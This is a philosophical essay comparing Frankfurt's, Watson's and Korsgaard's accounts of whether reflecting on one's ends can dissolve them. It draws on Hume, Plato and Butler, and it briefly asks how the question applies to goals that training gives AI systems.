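# Whether reflection can dissolve an agent's ends: Frankfurt, Watson, Korsgaard and the case of AI

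## What it is to want, to value and to reflect

Philosophers of action, who study what it is to act and to act for a reason, have long disagreed about what happens when people examine their own ends. A person can want something and ask whether it is worth wanting. The American philosophers Gary Watson and Christine Korsgaard hold, in different ways, that an end which fails this examination loses its claim on the person. Harry Frankfurt, whose work both discuss, held that our deepest ends rest on what we cannot help caring about. The dispute also bears on the argument that a more reflective AI system would revise the goals its training gave it.

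### Ends, desires and values

Suppose a woman started playing the cello at six because her father insisted, and thirty years later she still practises most evenings. She buys strings in order to practise, and she practises scales in order to play better. If someone asks what the playing is for, she has no further purpose to offer. Playing is a final end for her, which means she pursues it for its own sake.

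Someone who would rather stay on the sofa and watch television tonight has a desire, in the broad sense in which philosophers use the word. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) uses it for virtually any motive that could help explain an intentional action. Valuing is narrower, because to value something is to consider it worth wanting or doing, not merely to feel drawn to it.

Desire and value often agree, but Watson describes two ways they can differ. A person may place no value at all on what she desires. More commonly, she values it, but less than the strength of her desire would suggest. The cellist, for example, sees some value in an evening of television and thinks practice matters more, but she may watch television anyway. "What she most wants" can therefore mean either her strongest desire or what she ranks highest.

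An observer cannot tell the difference from the object of the want alone. In Watson's example, someone may want to eat because she is hungry or because she thinks she ought to keep her strength up. She wants the same thing in both cases, but the want has a different source.

Reflective scrutiny is stepping back from a desire or a value and asking whether it gives one a reason to act. In her lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) describes a person who feels a strong impulse to act and then steps back to look at it. This gives her some distance from the impulse, so it no longer dominates her, and she now faces the question of whether it is really a reason to act. Korsgaard thinks that other animals never face this question, because their attention is on the world, not on their own desires. Korsgaard does not suppose that people see into themselves perfectly, and a person can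 step back from a desire she partly misunderstands.

The cellist can reflect on her desire to watch television, and she will probably conclude that it is a poor reason to skip practice. Reflecting on her desire to play the cello is harder. She can decide whether to practise scales by checking whether they improve her playing, but she has no further goal against which to check whether playing is worth her evenings. Final ends are therefore the difficult case for any account of reflection.

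### What reason can do: Hume and Plato

*Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines practical reason as the general human capacity to resolve, through reflection, the question of what one is to do. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much of that question reasoning can resolve.

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume makes the classic case for a modest answer in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. For Hume, reason discovers truths, such as those of arithmetic and of cause and effect, but none of these moves a person who does not already care about something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what it will take to pay his debts. The prospect of pleasure or pain first gives a person a liking for something or an aversion to it. Reasoning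 then finds out what would bring the thing about or keep it away, and the impulse spreads to those causes, so reasoning directs the impulse but does not create it.

Hume drew from this the stronger conclusion that reason cannot resist a passion either, because only a contrary impulse can hold an impulse back and reason has none of its own. He therefore called reason "the slave of the passions".

Scrutiny would still end many everyday wants. Hume gives the example of wanting a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent. Once he is convinced that he is wrong about the taste, the longing stops. In the same way, a person who wills an action only as a means becomes indifferent to it on learning that it does not work. But when a passion involves no false belief and no badly chosen means, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn it". Hume argued that a passion cannot be false because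 it does not represent anything, any more than being thirsty or being over five feet tall does. So if the cellist's love of playing rests on no mistake of fact, then on Hume's account her reasoning can tell her only how to play more or better.

Plato had given reason a larger role some two thousand years earlier. In Book IV of his *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Socrates, the main speaker, considers thirsty people who refuse to drink. He starts from the principle that the same part of a thing cannot act in opposite ways towards the same object at the same time. Thirst drives these people to drink, so something else in them must hold them back. Socrates identifies it as the part of the soul that calculates and reflects on better and worse. He later adds a third part, the source of anger, which normally sides with reason. He says the reasoning part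 ought to rule because it is wise and looks ahead on behalf of the whole soul.

The thirsty man does not settle the matter in Plato's favour, because Hume can also explain why people hold back. He attributed it to what he called calm passions, among them love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for what is good, which disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason. On Hume's account, then, the man's thirst is overcome by a quieter desire, perhaps the desire to stay alive. Plato instead attributes the man's restraint to a judgement about what is good, which moves him by itself.

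Watson restates the contrast in terms of decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, and his version makes it easier to see exactly where the two pictures divide. On the standard model an agent ranks the possible outcomes of her actions and gives each a number, its initial value. She estimates how probable each outcome is if she takes a given action. The expected desirability of the action is then

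expected desirability = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action × initial value of the outcome)

and a rational agent takes the action with the highest total.

We can illustrate this with invented numbers. The cellist has a concert on Saturday. Playing well is worth 10 to her and playing badly is worth 2. If she practises tonight, she has an 80 per cent chance of playing well. If she watches television, she has a 50 per cent chance, but she also gets a pleasant evening, worth 1. Practising comes to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 and television comes to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 7, so she should practise. If the evening of television were worth 5 to her instead of 1, its total would be 11, and she should watch television.

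On Hume's view, as Watson presents it, we use reason to calculate probabilities and totals, and it works equally well with any initial values. If the cellist gives an evening of television a 5, she reasons from there. On Plato's view, we also use reason to set the initial values. She can ask whether an evening of television merits a 5, and she uses reason to answer that question just as she does for the arithmetic.

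Watson argues that the two pictures differ in their views of human psychology, and not only over what to call "reason". On Plato's view, thinking something good is different from merely desiring it, and thinking it good already brings a want with it. Evaluation is therefore a source of motivation separate from appetite. It also follows that a person can desire to do something without thinking she has any reason to do it. Watson's own theory starts from this point and separates the considerations that determine what an agent judges best from those that actually move her.

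### Power and authority

If judging a thing good differs from feeling drawn to it, then a motive's strength does not settle how much it ought to count. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English bishop, supplied the vocabulary for this distinction in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*. In the second sermon he responds to an imagined opponent who argues that animals act according to their nature when they follow whichever instinct is strongest at the time, and that human beings should be free to do the same. On this view, the man in whom conscience is strongest follows conscience, the ambitious man follows ambition, and neither has grounds to blame the other.

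Butler replies with two cases. An animal follows bait into a snare and dies, and its action fits its nature entirely. A man foresees the same ruin and rushes into it for the sake of a present pleasure. He too follows his strongest desire, yet Butler thinks his action does not fit his nature. Butler concludes that self-concern is superior in kind to appetite, whichever is stronger at the time. The action cannot be unnatural just because it went against the man's cool concern for his own good, since holding back would have gone against his appetite, and there is nothing unnatural in refusing a pleasure that leads to ruin. Relative strength cannot explain it either, because the appetite was the stronger of the two.

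He then says the same of conscience, the faculty by which people survey their own motives and approve or disapprove of them. He calls this the familiar distinction between mere power and authority. In civil government, it is the difference between what someone is able to do and what is lawful. Within a person, appetite may defeat conscience any number of times, but each victory is a usurpation, and conscience keeps the right to govern.

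Butler believed that God designed human nature this way, but the distinction does not depend on that belief, and Korsgaard adopts it without the theology. She observes that reflection does not have irresistible power over us, and that we do not always do what we decide on reflection to do. Still, a person who reflects cannot help thinking that she ought to do what she concludes she has reason to do.

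For Butler, conscience has authority whether or not a person acknowledges it. The dispute among Frankfurt, Watson and Korsgaard is mostly about authority in a narrower sense, which is how far the agent herself regards a motive as a reason to act. A motive's power is its capacity to move her. On a tired evening, her desire to watch television may have more power than her other motives even though she sees little reason to act on it.

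### Values that answer to reasons

A theory of valuing is reason-responsive if it holds that to value something is, at least in part, to believe there are reasons for wanting or doing it. On such a theory, scrutiny can change a person's values directly. Suppose the cellist looks for what makes playing worth her time and concludes that nothing does. She has then stopped valuing it in this sense, even if she still reaches for the bow at eight o'clock, much as a smoker reaches for a cigarette. She may have overlooked something wonderful about the cello, but her valuing depends on what she takes the reasons to be.

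Watson's and Korsgaard's theories belong to this family, but Frankfurt's does not. He began from the idea that people have desires about their own desires, and later argued that a person's deepest values rest on a kind of caring she cannot give up at will.

The literature on free will uses a nearly identical phrase, "reasons-responsiveness", with a different meaning. There it is a condition on control over action. In *Precis of My Way*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer (2010) explains the purpose of this condition by asking what sort of control a person needs in order to be morally responsible for what he does. A driver might steer his car to the right without knowing that the steering is faulty and that the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn another way. He could not have made the car go left, but he did guide it to the right, just as he would have guided a sound car.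 Fischer calls this guidance control, and he argues that responsibility requires no more control than this.

An agent has guidance control of an action when the process that produced it is his own and responds to reasons. The first condition rules out secret manipulation of his brain. To test the second, Fischer holds fixed the kind of process that actually led to the action, such as ordinary deliberation, and asks whether the agent would have acted differently in a range of situations that gave him good reason to. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza work out how much responsiveness is enough. They distinguish recognising reasons from reacting to them, which means choosing in line with the reasons one recognises, and they set the stricter standard for recognising. They call this "moderate" reasons-responsiveness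 because they think the strong version demands too much of responsible agents and the weak version too little.

Reasons-responsiveness in this sense describes the process behind an action, whereas a reason-responsive theory of valuing describes what valuing consists in. A person can satisfy either description without the other. Suppose Frankfurt is right that the cellist cannot help caring about the cello, and her caring isn't based on reasons. The process behind her playing can still respond to reasons, since she would stop if the kitchen caught fire. Conversely, a drinker may value sobriety for reasons he could list, yet drink out of a craving that none of those reasons would restrain.

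The nearest thing to an end in a language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, is a trained goal, which is an end or preference that an AI system shows because of how its developers trained it. An instruction that a user types into one conversation does not count. A language model contains a very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces. Its developers first adjust these numbers until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then adjust them further so that it produces more of the responses they want and fewer of those they do not. Nobody writes the resulting goals in line by line. If a model declines to help with a weapon no matter who asks, it does so largely because these adjustments made refusal more likely. The definition concerns only behaviour and its cause, so it leaves open whether the system values anything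 in Watson's sense.

The cellist knows how she came to play. If she asks whether playing deserves the hours she gives it, she may find that only habit and her father's approval kept her at it, and sell the instrument. She may instead find that she would choose it again, and return to it with fewer doubts than before. Does examining one's ends tend to dissolve them or to strengthen them?

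## Frankfurt's view that values rest on what we cannot help caring about

Harry Frankfurt's work suggests that whether reflection can dissolve an end depends on what a person examines. She can step back from a desire and disown it so completely that it no longer counts with her. But on his view her deepest ends never rested on reasons, so looking for reasons and finding none does not weaken them. Frankfurt, who taught philosophy at Princeton, developed this position over some thirty years, starting from a theory of free will.

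### Desires about desires

Frankfurt published his theory of the will in 1971, in the article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines its main terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A person's will is whichever desire actually leads them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, and a second-order volition is the wish that a particular desire be one's will.

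One evening the cellist is tired and wants to watch television, but she also wants to practise. Both are first-order desires. If she wants the desire to practise to be the one that moves her to act, she has a second-order volition. She can also have second-order desires that are not volitions. For example, she might be curious about the stage fright her pupils describe and want to feel the urge to run off the stage, without wanting to act on it.

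Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a "wanton". Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, takes wantons to include non-human animals and perhaps some human beings, who act on whichever inclination is strongest. A wanton may deliberate carefully about how to get what he wants, but he takes no interest in whether his desires are desirable.

Frankfurt illustrates the difference with drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts against his own will, moved by what the article, as quoted by Rostbøll, calls "a force other than his own". The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict wants his craving to move him. On Scanlon's (2002) account in *Reasons and Passions*, this man is morally responsible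 for taking the drug because he acts freely, yet he lacks free will because it is only a coincidence that he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

Watson objected that a desire about a desire is just one more desire, with no special authority unless the person already identifies with it. Frankfurt's later work centres on identification. Scanlon reread twenty-five years of Frankfurt's articles and noticed that their emphasis had moved from freedom and moral responsibility towards an ideal of psychic health, in which a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of her desires.

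### How a desire loses its claim

For Frankfurt, a person's ordinary desires do not by themselves give her reasons, and reflection can work on them. His Tanner Lectures at Stanford, *Taking Ourselves Seriously & Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2004), start from the human ability to divide one's own mind and watch what goes on in it. A person who does this finds a mass of psychic raw material. She mostly accepts it without noticing, and sometimes only with weary resignation. By accepting it, she identifies with it, and its force becomes her own.

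Sometimes a person does not accept a thought or impulse that occurs to her. Frankfurt mentions an obsessive thought that the sun is about to explode and a wild impulse to jump out of a window, and he compares them to muscle spasms. They occur in a person's mind, but they are not what she thinks or wants. She may push such a thought or impulse away and refuse to count it when she decides what to do, which he calls externalising it. She need not do this deliberately, and he describes it as a kind of immune response of the mind that can start without her knowing.

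Frankfurt denies the view, held by some philosophers, that every desire gives a person at least a weak reason to satisfy it. He says a desire gives her "a problem", because she now has to identify with it or dissociate herself from it. If she identifies with it, she gives it some place among her priorities, perhaps a very low one. If she dissociates herself from it, she gives it no place at all.

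Frankfurt's example is a father who adores his son and one day, out of nowhere, feels a desire to kill him. Firing a pistol at the boy would satisfy the desire, but Frankfurt holds that the father has no reason at all to shoot, because he wholeheartedly recoils from the desire and killing his son is not among his goals. Frankfurt rejects as preposterous the view that the father has a weak reason to fire, outweighed by much stronger reasons to keep his son alive. The desire might still overpower the father, but it would then rule him as a tyrant does, without legitimate authority, which is close to what Butler said about appetite and conscience.

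Here Frankfurt allows reflection more effect than Hume did. The father's desire need not rest on any mistake of the kind Hume thought reasoning could correct, yet the father can shut it out by an act of will, without proof that it is mistaken. For Frankfurt, the will is the ultimate source of practical authority. This is why he can hold that a person may reject stray desires outright and still deny that a person's deepest ends need rational backing.

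### Caring and love

A person can identify with a desire without caring about its object. Frankfurt imagines someone who idly wants to flick away a crumb. She is willing to act on the desire, but she would not mind if it vanished. When a person cares about something, she wants to go on wanting it. A cellist who cares about playing will see it as a lapse if her interest fades, and may go to a concert to revive it.

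Frankfurt thinks that things are important to a person only because of what she cares about. She need not care about the thing directly, or even know that it exists. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about their health.

Frankfurt supports the claim with a regress. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, since trivial differences do not count. So to know whether the cello is important, the cellist must already be able to tell whether the difference it makes to her life is important, and the same question arises about that difference. He argues that she can stop the regress only at something she in fact cares about. If she tried to set aside everything she cares about and ask what she ought to care about, she would have nothing to start from.

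Frankfurt uses "love" for a particular kind of caring that has little to do with romance or infatuation. His purest example is parents' love for their small children, but a person can also love a country, a tradition or an ideal. Quinn, reviewing Frankfurt's short 2004 book *The Reasons of Love*, identifies four features of this love. The lover wants the good of what he loves for its own sake. He accepts no substitute for it, however similar. He takes its interests as his own, so he gains when it does well and suffers when it does badly. He cannot start or stop loving it simply by deciding to.

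Frankfurt holds that things become valuable to us because we love them, whereas most people would say that we love things because we see something good in them. Frankfurt (2000), in *Some Mysteries of Love*, discusses a case in which a man can save only one of two drowning people, a stranger and his wife. Bernard Williams had argued that the man has "one thought too many" if he looks for a general principle that permits saving her. Frankfurt thinks that even the thought "it's my wife" is superfluous, and that the marriage is beside the point, since the two might detest each other. If the man loves her, her being in trouble is already his reason to save her. Love creates reasons because part of loving someone is taking her needs as reasons to act.

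Frankfurt offers his love for his children as evidence that love need not respond to reasons. They are precious to him because he loves them, and he loved them before he knew much about their characters. He says that if he counted only the merits they have independently of his love, he could not rank them above many things he loves much less. If they turned out to be ferociously wicked, he might regret loving them, but he suspects he would go on loving them.

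He says the same about staying alive. Williams had suggested that a person's projects give her a reason to go on living, but Frankfurt thinks this describes only people who are seriously depressed. The rest of us want worthwhile projects because we intend to go on living and would prefer not to be bored. Natural selection has presumably made us love living, and we start asking for reasons to live only when that love has weakened.

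The examples are well chosen, but they may not carry over to every final end. Parents love newborns they know almost nothing about, but few people come to love the cello before they have heard one. Frankfurt grants that perceived value can arouse love and claims only that it doesn't have to. Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, adds that reasons can serve purposes other than proof. A person who explains why she cares about her work, by describing its satisfactions and how it connects with her other commitments, makes her caring intelligible without supposing that her listener must now care about it too.

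### What we cannot bring ourselves to do

Hume said that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. Frankfurt agrees that this preference breaks no rule of logic, but he thinks we would call anyone who had it crazy and mean it literally. Such a person may reason perfectly well, but his will is defective because he is prepared to make a choice that the rest of us could not bring ourselves to make under any circumstances. Something would also be wrong with someone who decided to spare the world only after carefully weighing the matter.

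Frankfurt calls it a volitional necessity when a person cannot help caring about something. Some of these necessities belong to human nature, such as caring about staying alive, escaping crippling injury, keeping some contact with others and avoiding endless boredom. Others vary from person to person, such as a woman's devotion to her brother or to chamber music, and can end during a person's life.

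An addict cannot help himself either, so Frankfurt has to explain how love differs from compulsion. As in his 1971 paper, the unwilling addict submits to his craving because it forces him to, whereas the lover endorses his love. Suppose a pill would end the cellist's attachment to the cello. If she would gladly take it, the attachment is a compulsion. If she could not bring herself to take it, Frankfurt would say that the necessity binding her comes from her own will. He concedes that often part of a person loves something and part of her does not, but to keep the discussion manageable he stipulates that a lover is always wholehearted.

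### Confidence in place of proof

In *The Reasons of Love*, in a passage that Moran quotes, Frankfurt says that the question of whether a person is right to care about the things she cares about is "systematically inchoate". To look for the best way to live, she must know what would make one life better than another, but if she knew that, she would already have her answer. So Frankfurt tells her to begin with the factual question of what she does care about. If she is still uneasy after answering it, he thinks she lacks confidence in what she herself is, and he would not send her to look for better arguments.

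Frankfurt compares his position to Descartes's. Descartes believed that he could not rely on his reasoning until he was sure that God had not given him a mind that erred even about what seemed clearest to him. Frankfurt thinks a person needs similar confidence in the necessities of her will. She gains it by understanding herself and accepting what she finds, and without it, he argues, she would not know where practical reasoning should start.

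Moran is not persuaded that the question is confused. Scientific inquiry also starts from beliefs and standards that inquirers already hold, and we don't call it circular, because they can revise those beliefs as they go. Likewise, a person has to begin from what they already care about, but that does not make those cares the final authority. Frankfurt could accept much of this, since he expects people to revise what they care about, but he thinks they can do so only in light of other things they care about.

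### What a reflective person should expect

These claims imply that someone who examines her ends will find desires she cannot accept and will externalise them. She may also find that two of her loves conflict, as in Frankfurt's example of worldly success and peace of mind. He thinks that as she learns what each involves, she will often discover that one matters more to her. She may find that something she loves is not what she took it to be, or that she has misread her own heart. Each of these discoveries can change what she pursues.

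Frankfurt holds that once the cellist has learned all she can about herself and the things she cares about, there is "nothing else to get right." She may know by now that she started playing because her father insisted. For Frankfurt, that history does not count against her love of the cello if she stands behind it today. If none of her other loves conflicts with it either, she has no basis for doubting it, and Frankfurt adds that holding back would itself be arbitrary. She should therefore come out of the examination more settled in her deepest ends than she went in.

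On Frankfurt's account, reflection can still end a love that depended on a mistake about its object. It can also leave a person stuck, because he allows that two of her loves may conflict irreducibly. She must then cut herself off from one part of herself or live with the turmoil. Quinn doubts that we should always want such conflicts to end, and points to Augustine, whose later creativity he attributes partly to a long spiritual crisis.

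The prediction is also hard to test. If a person examines an end she cherishes and loses it, Frankfurt can reply that it was never among the things she could not help caring about. This reply would make the prediction empty unless one identified her deepest cares beforehand, perhaps by what she had given up for them, and then checked whether she still had them after reflection.

### Loving the wrong things

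A wholehearted racketeer might pass all of these tests. He understands his business and himself, and he feels no inner conflict. Quinn notes that for Frankfurt a person can be wholehearted while loving horrendously bad things and leading a thoroughly wicked life. By the reasoning above, such a person should become more settled in his wickedness the more he reflects. Many readers will conclude that Frankfurt's view leaves no room for the idea of loving the wrong things.

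In "Getting It Right", the second of the Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt replies that love can "go absolutely wrong" in plenty of ways, meaning the conflicts and misunderstandings just described. He also thinks morality has all the objectivity it needs. On his account, moral principles set out how people should live together given what human beings cannot help caring about. They describe an ideal that we love, and when someone deliberately violates it we are angry with him, as we are with anyone who injures something we love.

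Frankfurt has less to offer people whose wills differ radically from ours. He says that someone who loved death or misery for its own sake would have a deformed will, but such a person would have made no error that we could point out, and arguing with him about his ends would be useless. More ordinary opponents may also want to destroy what we love without having made any mistake. We can then keep apart from them or "slug it out". Frankfurt admits that this is discouraging but regards it as a fact of life.

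Suikkanen, in *The Possibility of Love Independent Reasons*, thinks this concedes far too much. He describes a man who is about to rape a stranger. The man loves neither her nor any ideal of how people should treat one another, so on Frankfurt's view he has no reason to stop. Suikkanen is as certain that the man has a reason to stop as he is of having hands, so he will not give up that belief for an argument whose premises are less certain.

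Suikkanen considers two replies Frankfurt might make. The first appeals to the loves that all human beings share, but the man can commit his crime and still keep his health, his life and the company of others. The second is that the act is wrong and the man evil, whatever he loves. Suikkanen agrees that Frankfurt can say so, but argues that the man would still have no reason to act otherwise, and that moral demands look hollow if they give some people no reason to comply.

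Suikkanen then looks for the mistake in the regress argument. Frankfurt reasons that because a person can recognise importance only through what she already loves, nothing else is important to her. Suikkanen asks why there could not be important things that she is unable to recognise, and draws a parallel with belief. Some Japanese soldiers stayed on small Pacific islands until the early 1970s, convinced that the Second World War was still going on. Because of what they already believed, they dismissed every sign of peace as enemy propaganda, yet those signs were surely reasons to change their minds. In the same way, someone may have reason to love a thing even if nothing she loves now would let her see that reason. We can ask what she would love if she were better informed and more consistent, and whether the things she loves are worth loving.

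Suikkanen claims only that Frankfurt's argument does not rule such reasons out, and the parallel does show this. The appeal to better information does little damage to Frankfurt's account, since he says in a footnote that it could easily include what we would care about if we were properly acquainted with it. The question whether something is worth loving, regardless of what anyone loves, is a more serious problem for him. The soldiers were wrong because the war had ended, and Frankfurt denies that there is any comparable fact about what deserves love. Suikkanen's best evidence that there is such a fact is still the case of the man and the stranger. It is strong evidence, because it is very hard to believe that the man has no reason to stop.

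Even if he has one, he might reflect for years without finding it. The soldiers had excellent reasons to believe the war was over, and they used their reasoning to explain them away.

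## Watson's view that valuing is judging worthwhile

For Frankfurt, a lover cannot lose his love by finding no reasons for it, because he never loved for reasons. Watson, by contrast, thinks that to value something is to judge it worthwhile, so a person who examines one of her ends is checking a judgement and may find she no longer agrees with it. He published this view in *Free Agency*, four years after Frankfurt's article on the will, as part of an answer to a problem about freedom.

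On a familiar view, people are free to the extent that they can do what they want. Anyone who does something intentionally was able to do it and, in the broad sense, wanted to, so a kleptomaniac's thefts would count as free actions. Isaiah Berlin used such cases against the claim that freedom is compatible with determinism, the thesis that earlier events fix everything that happens. He asked why, if determinism is true, we should hold ordinary people responsible when we excuse compulsive choosers. Watson replies that the kleptomaniac differs from ordinary people because his desire to steal moves him independently of what he judges worth doing, and that this difference has nothing to do with determinism. When he acts on his strongest desire, his own will prevents him from getting what he values most.

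### Wanting what one sees no good in

Watson uses two cases to show that a person can desire something without valuing it at all. In one, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. In the other, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The mother sees no value in drowning the child, not even a small value that her other concerns outweigh.

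Frankfurt later reached the same verdict on the father who suddenly wants to kill his son, but he based it on the father's wholehearted rejection of the desire. For Watson, it is enough that the mother sees nothing good in drowning her child, and she need not have any attitude towards the urge itself.

Impulses like these pass quickly, but Watson thinks a person can be estranged in the same way from a lasting desire. He compares a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil with a celibate who has decided that abstinence will make his life most fulfilling. The celibate considered the value of sex when he decided, so he thinks he is giving something up, even if he gains far more. The other man gave his inclinations no weight, and thinks he loses nothing by abstaining.

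Scrutiny therefore dissolves an end only if the agent stops seeing any value in it. If the cellist stops playing to look after a sick brother, she is in the celibate's position. She has found something that matters more, but she still values playing and may well go back to it.

Watson concedes that an unsatisfied desire can give a person a reason of a sort, since it may torment her or interfere with her other plans. But this is a reason to get rid of the desire, and a tranquilliser or a cold shower would do that as well as satisfying it. Someone who pursues a thing she values wants the thing, not merely relief from wanting it. Watson also concedes that his pure cases may be rare. Even the man who blames the devil might have to admit that sex would be pleasant, although Watson doubts this, because a man so anxious might not enjoy it. The cellist's evening of television, in which she does see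 some good, is the more common kind of case.

Watson allows that what a person finds worthwhile can depend on desires that she never chose and that no judgement produced. People value dinner partly because they get hungry. If someone offered to remove their hunger permanently and feed them on tasteless capsules, many would feel they were losing something worthwhile, and a creature without appetites could not fully understand why. This brings Watson closer to Hume than his talk of reason and appetite might suggest. He still differs from Hume in that the person who values dinner judges it good to have the appetite and to indulge it, and she could come to judge otherwise.

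### What a person judges best and what moves her

Watson distinguishes a person's values from her other wants. Her values are the principles and ends she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admits that few people have a worked-out plan for such a life, but most have some long-term aims and some principles they are willing to defend.

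The test has to specify a cool moment because a desire, like drink, can distort a person's judgement while it lasts. At nine in the evening the cellist may sincerely say that a musician needs her rest, and by breakfast she may think this was nonsense. What she says at such times is poor evidence of what she values, and Watson grants that this makes a person's values harder to identify.

He then distinguishes two systems in the agent. Her valuational system is the set of considerations that, combined with her factual beliefs and probability estimates, yields judgements of the form "all things considered, this is the thing for me to do". Her motivational system is the set of considerations that move her to act. The two systems agree when the cellist judges that she should practise and does so for that reason, but they differ when she makes the same judgement and turns on the television instead.

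An agent's values and motivations must overlap a good deal, because to value something is partly to want it. If someone claimed to value music but never felt any inclination to play or listen, even when she had the chance, we would stop believing her. Watson calls a person a free agent to the extent that she can translate her values into action. On this definition only God, as traditionally conceived, would be entirely free, since his judgement would be his only source of motivation. Other animals, as we normally think of them, have appetites and perhaps passions but no valuational system. Human beings have both sources of motivation, and Watson says they are typically less free than more.

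Watson notes that his distinction does not separate weakness of will from compulsion. The cellist who watches television out of weakness and the kleptomaniac who steals under compulsion both act against their judgement. To tell them apart, he thinks, we would need to look more carefully at what it means to call a desire strong.

### Disclaiming an end

A person's valuational system makes up her standpoint, the point of view from which she judges the world. Watson argues that she can dissociate herself from parts of this system by disclaiming them, and that an end she has sincerely disclaimed no longer belongs to it. But she can reject some ends and principles only by relying on others that she still holds. If she rejected all of them together, she would have no standpoint left, and Watson says she would lose her identity as an agent.

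Suppose the cellist values music, honesty and her friends. An old friend persuades her that her playing has always been a way of showing off, disguised as devotion to music. Being honest, she agrees, and she sees nothing worthwhile in showing off. She has disclaimed playing from the standpoint of her other values. Years later she may question honesty too, perhaps because her frankness has hurt people she loves, and she will then be relying on what she thinks she owes her friends. But she cannot question music, honesty, friendship and everything else she values all at once, because she would have no values left to judge them by.

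So scrutiny can dissolve any particular end, but not all of them at once. Watson does not claim that any given end will fail under scrutiny. His argument is also compatible with a person replacing her ends one at a time until none of the original ones remain. She would have a standpoint at every stage, though it would be a different one by the end.

Part of this follows from his definitions. If a person's values are the ends she would stand behind in a cool moment, then an end she has sincerely repudiated cannot be one of them. The substantive claim underlying this is Platonic, that judging a thing worthwhile can by itself move a person. The cellist may still play after she disclaims playing, since the end may keep its place in her motivational system.

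Like Watson, Frankfurt thinks that people revise what they care about only in the light of other things they care about. But Frankfurt also thinks that there are particular things a person cannot help caring about, and that examining them will not remove them. Watson requires only that she keep some ends, but they need not be any particular ones. He also allows that her standpoint may include conflicts she cannot resolve or questions on which she does not know what to think, although he suspects that a person who is split severely enough between two standpoints has none.

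### Why higher-order desires do not settle the matter

In 1971 Frankfurt explained identification by second-order volitions. Watson asks why a person could not be a wanton about these as well. The cellist wants to practise, wants to watch television, and also wants the first desire to win. But adding this third desire to the conflict does not explain why any of the three should have a special place. She may not care whether her second-order volition is satisfied. If we add a third-order desire to support it, we can ask the same question about that one.

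Frankfurt had seen the difficulty. He wrote that nothing except common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" stops a person from forming desires of higher and higher orders. Still, he thought she could stop without being arbitrary if she identified herself decisively with one of her first-order desires, since a decisive commitment leaves no further question to ask. Watson finds this reply lame if it means only that she refuses to go any higher, because her refusal would itself be arbitrary. If instead the commitment gives the desire its standing, then the orders of desire don't explain that standing, and she could just as well commit herself to a course of action without having desires about desires.

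Piper (1985) makes the same objection in *Two Conceptions of the Self*. If I refuse to consider your side of an argument, my refusal does not settle which of us is right. Similarly, a person who is too tired or uninterested to keep examining her desires does not give authority to the desire at which she stopped. Piper adds that if Frankfurt's picture were accurate, any commitment would look arbitrary on reflection, and people would suffer from what she calls moral paralysis. They could never act without reservations, because they could always doubt the worth of whatever desire was moving them. Yet people often do act with conviction, so she concludes that something other than a hierarchy of desires must be supporting them.

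Watson suggests that Frankfurt has the order of events wrong. Frankfurt's agent starts with a set of desires and then decides which of them she wants to act on. Watson thinks people more often ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and they often come to value options they had not previously wanted. Suppose a school asks the cellist to teach a weekly class. She has never wanted to teach, but she decides that the class is worth teaching and so comes to want to teach it. She will then also want this new desire to prevail over her wish to stay at home on Thursdays, since whatever makes the class worth teaching is a reason to want that. Her second-order volition therefore comes from her judgement about the class.

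Piper later returned to this argument in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, where she accuses Watson of rejecting too much. When people decide what to do, they consider, among other things, whether the action suits the kind of person they aspire to be, and she thinks his account leaves no room for this. The charge seems overstated, because Watson says only that people do not usually begin by asking which of their desires should win. The cellist might well ask whether she wants to be someone who teaches, but to answer she would have to consider whether that is a good way to be, which is again a judgement of worth.

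### Frankfurt's reply: satisfaction

Decisive commitment was only Frankfurt's first answer to the regress. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt brought in further ideas to stop it, among them wholeheartedness and satisfaction. He presented the idea of satisfaction in *The Faintest Passion*. A person identifies with a desire if she has a higher-order desire in its favour and is satisfied with that higher-order desire, meaning that she has no wish to change it. Because satisfaction is the absence of such a wish, the cellist does not need a third-order desire to approve of her second-order one. It is enough that nothing in her resists it.

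This halts the regress, but it is less clear that doing so gives the desire any authority. A person may have no wish to change because she is exhausted or depressed, or because she has never thought about it. Piper's point about lack of stamina, made against the earlier reply, applies at least as strongly here. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, say that many have found the proposal insufficient, since an unopposed higher-order desire may still be arbitrary or unconnected to what the person values. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, thinks the more basic mistake is to make identification depend on a person's attitudes towards her own desires.

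Frankfurt could answer that the right kind of calm comes from understanding oneself, which would exclude the person who is merely worn out. But if the cellist has looked at how she lives and judged it acceptable, her judgement is what makes her calm the right kind, and that is Watson's view. If she has looked and simply feels no urge to change anything, her satisfaction is again only an absence of resistance, and a self-aware but apathetic person would qualify. Satisfaction describes a settled mind well, but it does not explain why what has settled there should count as a reason for her. Frankfurt may be content with this, since he thinks that at the deepest level a person needs confidence and not a justification.

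### Estrangement from one's own judgements

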